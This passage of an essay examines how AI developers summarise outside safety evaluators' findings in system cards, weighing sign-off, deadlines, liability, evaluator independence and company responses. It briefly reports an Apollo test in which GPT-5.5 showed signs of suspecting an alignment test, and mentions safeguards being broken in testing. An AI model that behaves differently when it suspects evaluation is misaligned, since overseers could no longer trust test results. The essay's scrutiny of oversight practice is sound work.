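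A developer that spots such a fault shouldn't print the score without comment. It can tell the evaluator and, if the evaluator disagrees, explain its objection beside the result. Neither step requires the developer to write the evaluator's conclusion.

Developers are also partly responsible for these mistakes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, which can make their work less rigorous. Developers largely control all three. Developers also make mistakes when they summarise, as OpenAI did when it presented a suspected partial cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour as the main one.

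OpenAI itself has explained why an awkward detail can be worth keeping. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but Apollo found signs in 52% of those samples that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. OpenAI wrote that this evidence "complicates interpretation of the result" but gives readers more information. A system card summary that keeps such details is likewise harder to interpret but more informative.

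### Deadlines and readability

If outside evaluators had to approve the text about their work, OpenAI would have needed approval from five named evaluators and four unnamed ones for its July card on GPT-5.6. If each could hold up the card, the release would have to wait for the slowest of the nine. The developer may also change the model or its safeguards in the final days before release, after an evaluator has approved text about an earlier version.

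A serious objection to giving evaluators a veto over the text is that a company willing to launch before an evaluator has checked its safeguards is unlikely to wait for agreement on wording. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the safeguards the UK AI Security Institute had broken, but that the Institute couldn't properly test whether the final version worked. OpenAI launched without waiting for that answer and relied on other outside testers, whose work it said had confirmed the fix.

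But a tight schedule only justifies giving evaluators a deadline. If an evaluator misses it, the developer can publish the card with a note that the section will follow. OpenAI already adds material to its cards after publication. Earlier testing would help too. Some evaluators told Axios that outsiders should test models during training instead of right before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that external deployment was no longer the important barrier for harm.

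Readability is a good reason for a developer to edit the text. Nine evaluators writing separately would differ in style, repeat one another, use different terms for the same model version and take up too much space. A single editor can fix all this. METR's Lucas Sato has acknowledged that OpenAI's card was clearer than METR's report about which version of GPT-5 METR had tested. So a developer could reasonably set a length, a template and common terms. METR drafted its section of the Opus 5.5 card and Anthropic could edit it, which suggests that a developer can edit for readability and still leave approval to the evaluator.

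### Liability, authorship and the launch message

The state AI laws make developers, not evaluators, liable for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers would reasonably hesitate to let outsiders write part of a document that could cost the company $1 million. Naming the evaluator as the author might not protect a developer that knew the passage was misleading.

This gives the developer a reason to refuse to print something false and to write its own claims itself, but it doesn't clearly favour a developer's summary over the evaluator's text. A developer that paraphrases also risks misstating the findings, and the evaluator's approval would help the developer show good faith. No court appears to have tested either argument, and a cautious lawyer might prefer that the developer say as little as possible about outside tests.

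A company could also argue that somebody has to answer for the whole card. Anthropic says it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. If six organisations wrote the safety case, the company could blame one of them when something went wrong. That is a good reason for the developer alone to write and sign its judgement that a model is safe enough to release. But the evaluator should answer for its own findings, and in most of OpenAI's recent sections readers can't tell who is answering for them.

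The last reason, which companies are least likely to give in public, is concern about press coverage. A launch is a sales event, and one alarming sentence from an evaluator can dominate the coverage. Journalists also get things wrong, as one did with METR's time horizon estimates. A developer can deal with this by adding context beside the finding. Softening the finding instead removes the warning that readers most need from an outsider.

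### What sign-off would cost evaluators

An evaluator might not want to sign a passage in a launch document because its name there can look like approval of the launch, even if it tested only one risk. The UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) warned in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too immature for outside tests to serve as certification. A disclaimer helps, but people who read only the evaluator's name will miss it.

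Signing also requires legal help. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report*. An evaluator that had to negotiate wording, corrections and liability for every card would need such help more often, and a small evaluator might be unable to afford it.

Arguing over a summary would also take up evaluators' staff time. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, so half a day of arguing would have used up a sixth of its testing time. Testing is already expensive. One evaluator told Axios that to test some cyber abilities responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

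The most worrying drawback of joint approval is the pressure to soften the text. Even in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which no company had to approve, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is often good judgement, but METR would feel more pressure to soften the text if it and the developer had to agree on every sentence before a deadline.

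Sign-off by the tester would also make a softened text more harmful. If OpenAI wrote a mild summary and labeled it as its own, METR could later distance itself from it, but if METR had signed off on the summary, critics could cite that approval against METR.

### Would developers invite fewer or friendlier evaluators?

Outside testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a veto can stop inviting the evaluator that uses it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few visible outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, so a developer wouldn't have to drop many.

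Hosting evaluators already takes effort. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support on our end". A commenter who seemed to know the project attributed this to changes to Anthropic's systems and turnover of contacts on both sides. A company that finds the work a nuisance may stop doing it for a minor reason.

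Some evidence counts against this fear. Four companies took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* without any right to approve the text, and Anthropic later gave up its veto over METR's reports. But the four companies controlled which of their secrets METR published, and could withdraw silently before approving anything, so the public wouldn't know if a fifth company had done so. Companies seem willing to give up control of the text when they can still decide which of their secrets are published and can withdraw.

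Developers may also offer outside researchers less than they promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the company's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

A developer could also keep using outside evaluators but choose friendlier ones. In September 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their outside testing, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there were many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Both matter for sign-off because, if the methods are unsettled, a friendly evaluator can choose a lenient one and defend it, and its signature would make the result look more reliable than it is.

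Critics of the field disagree about which way evaluators' ties would bias them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, as closely connected to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that puts much of its money into reducing extreme risks. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that evaluators have been attacked for being close to effective altruism.

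Evaluators may go easy on a company where their former colleagues work. Donors who fear that AI could destroy humanity may instead favour evaluators who find it dangerous. People move between organisations in any small field, so these ties alone don't show that an evaluator has changed a finding.

The promise of future work is a more direct problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic of the field, but METR's account of its own relationships supports the second point. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that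 needs the company's permission for its next test arguably does depend on it.

One reply from people who want stronger evaluators comes from Cotra, who expects that publishing more evidence would make it much harder for companies to get away with using overly friendly evaluators. This is convincing for published test results but less so for embedded work, where the company can redact most of the evidence.

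Another reply is to make outside scrutiny compulsory. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which has 47 authors, calls for credible audits based on deep access to private information, and says AI gets less rigorous outside checking than food supply chains or company accounts. AVERI, the organisation behind the paper, endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU Code already obliges its signatories to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A developer under such rules can't easily avoid outside evaluation, but it can still choose among the evaluators who qualify.

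The commenter on the 2024 post suggested a simpler rule: if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR must have access too. Companies would adopt the rule voluntarily, so they could abandon it. But while they followed it, METR could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access to the next model.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

The wording of a summary would matter less if developers reliably fixed what evaluators found. The most direct evidence on whether they do is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School. The center's researchers extracted 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

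The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding.

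Companies had responded in this way to only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. Policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a company that fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as not having responded. OpenAI's statement that it had mitigated "all findings" from four unnamed organisations probably wouldn't count as a response, because nobody outside the company could match a fix to a finding. The researchers also had to judge which responses were proportionate, and a developer might disagree.

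Some companies do respond to outside assessors. OpenAI says that assessors' feedback changed how it retrained gpt-oss to test the worst case, and Anthropic revised its risk reports after METR's criticism. But developers chose to publicise these examples or to work with METR on them, so the examples may not be typical.

The study therefore gives better evidence of poor disclosure than of inaction. For most serious findings, readers can't tell whether the company did anything. A developer could change this by adding a sentence or two under each finding to say how it responded, which wouldn't require any agreement on wording.

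### Which options hold up?

Requiring the evaluator's written consent is the worst option, because under release pressure a veto gives the developer a reason to drop the summary and gives both sides a reason to settle for vague wording. A signed list of agreements and disagreements suits a risk report, where METR has had weeks or months to consider each claim. Before a model launch, it would lead to either a delay or a hasty signature.

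None of the objections rules out adding a label and a link, which takes one line, but these do little for findings that appear only in the card. A fact-check with a deadline takes each side perhaps a day and protects the developer's secrets. It doesn't correct omissions, but a note that the evaluator objected would at least warn readers.

An evaluator-written section has worked at least once, for METR and Anthropic. It takes the evaluator more time than the other options that fit a launch schedule, and an organisation with less standing than METR might give way when the developer suggests edits.

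An abstract written by the evaluator is the best option, provided the access agreement requires the developer to print it. The developer could set a word limit and a deadline, remove secrets and dangerous details, and reply in a separate paragraph that also states what it fixed. The two sides wouldn't have to agree on the conclusion, so they would have less to argue over and less reason to soften it. However, the evaluator would have to spend scarce testing time on writing, and the developer would sometimes have to publish a paragraph it disagrees with at launch. The arrangement also wouldn't stop the developer from inviting a different evaluator next time.
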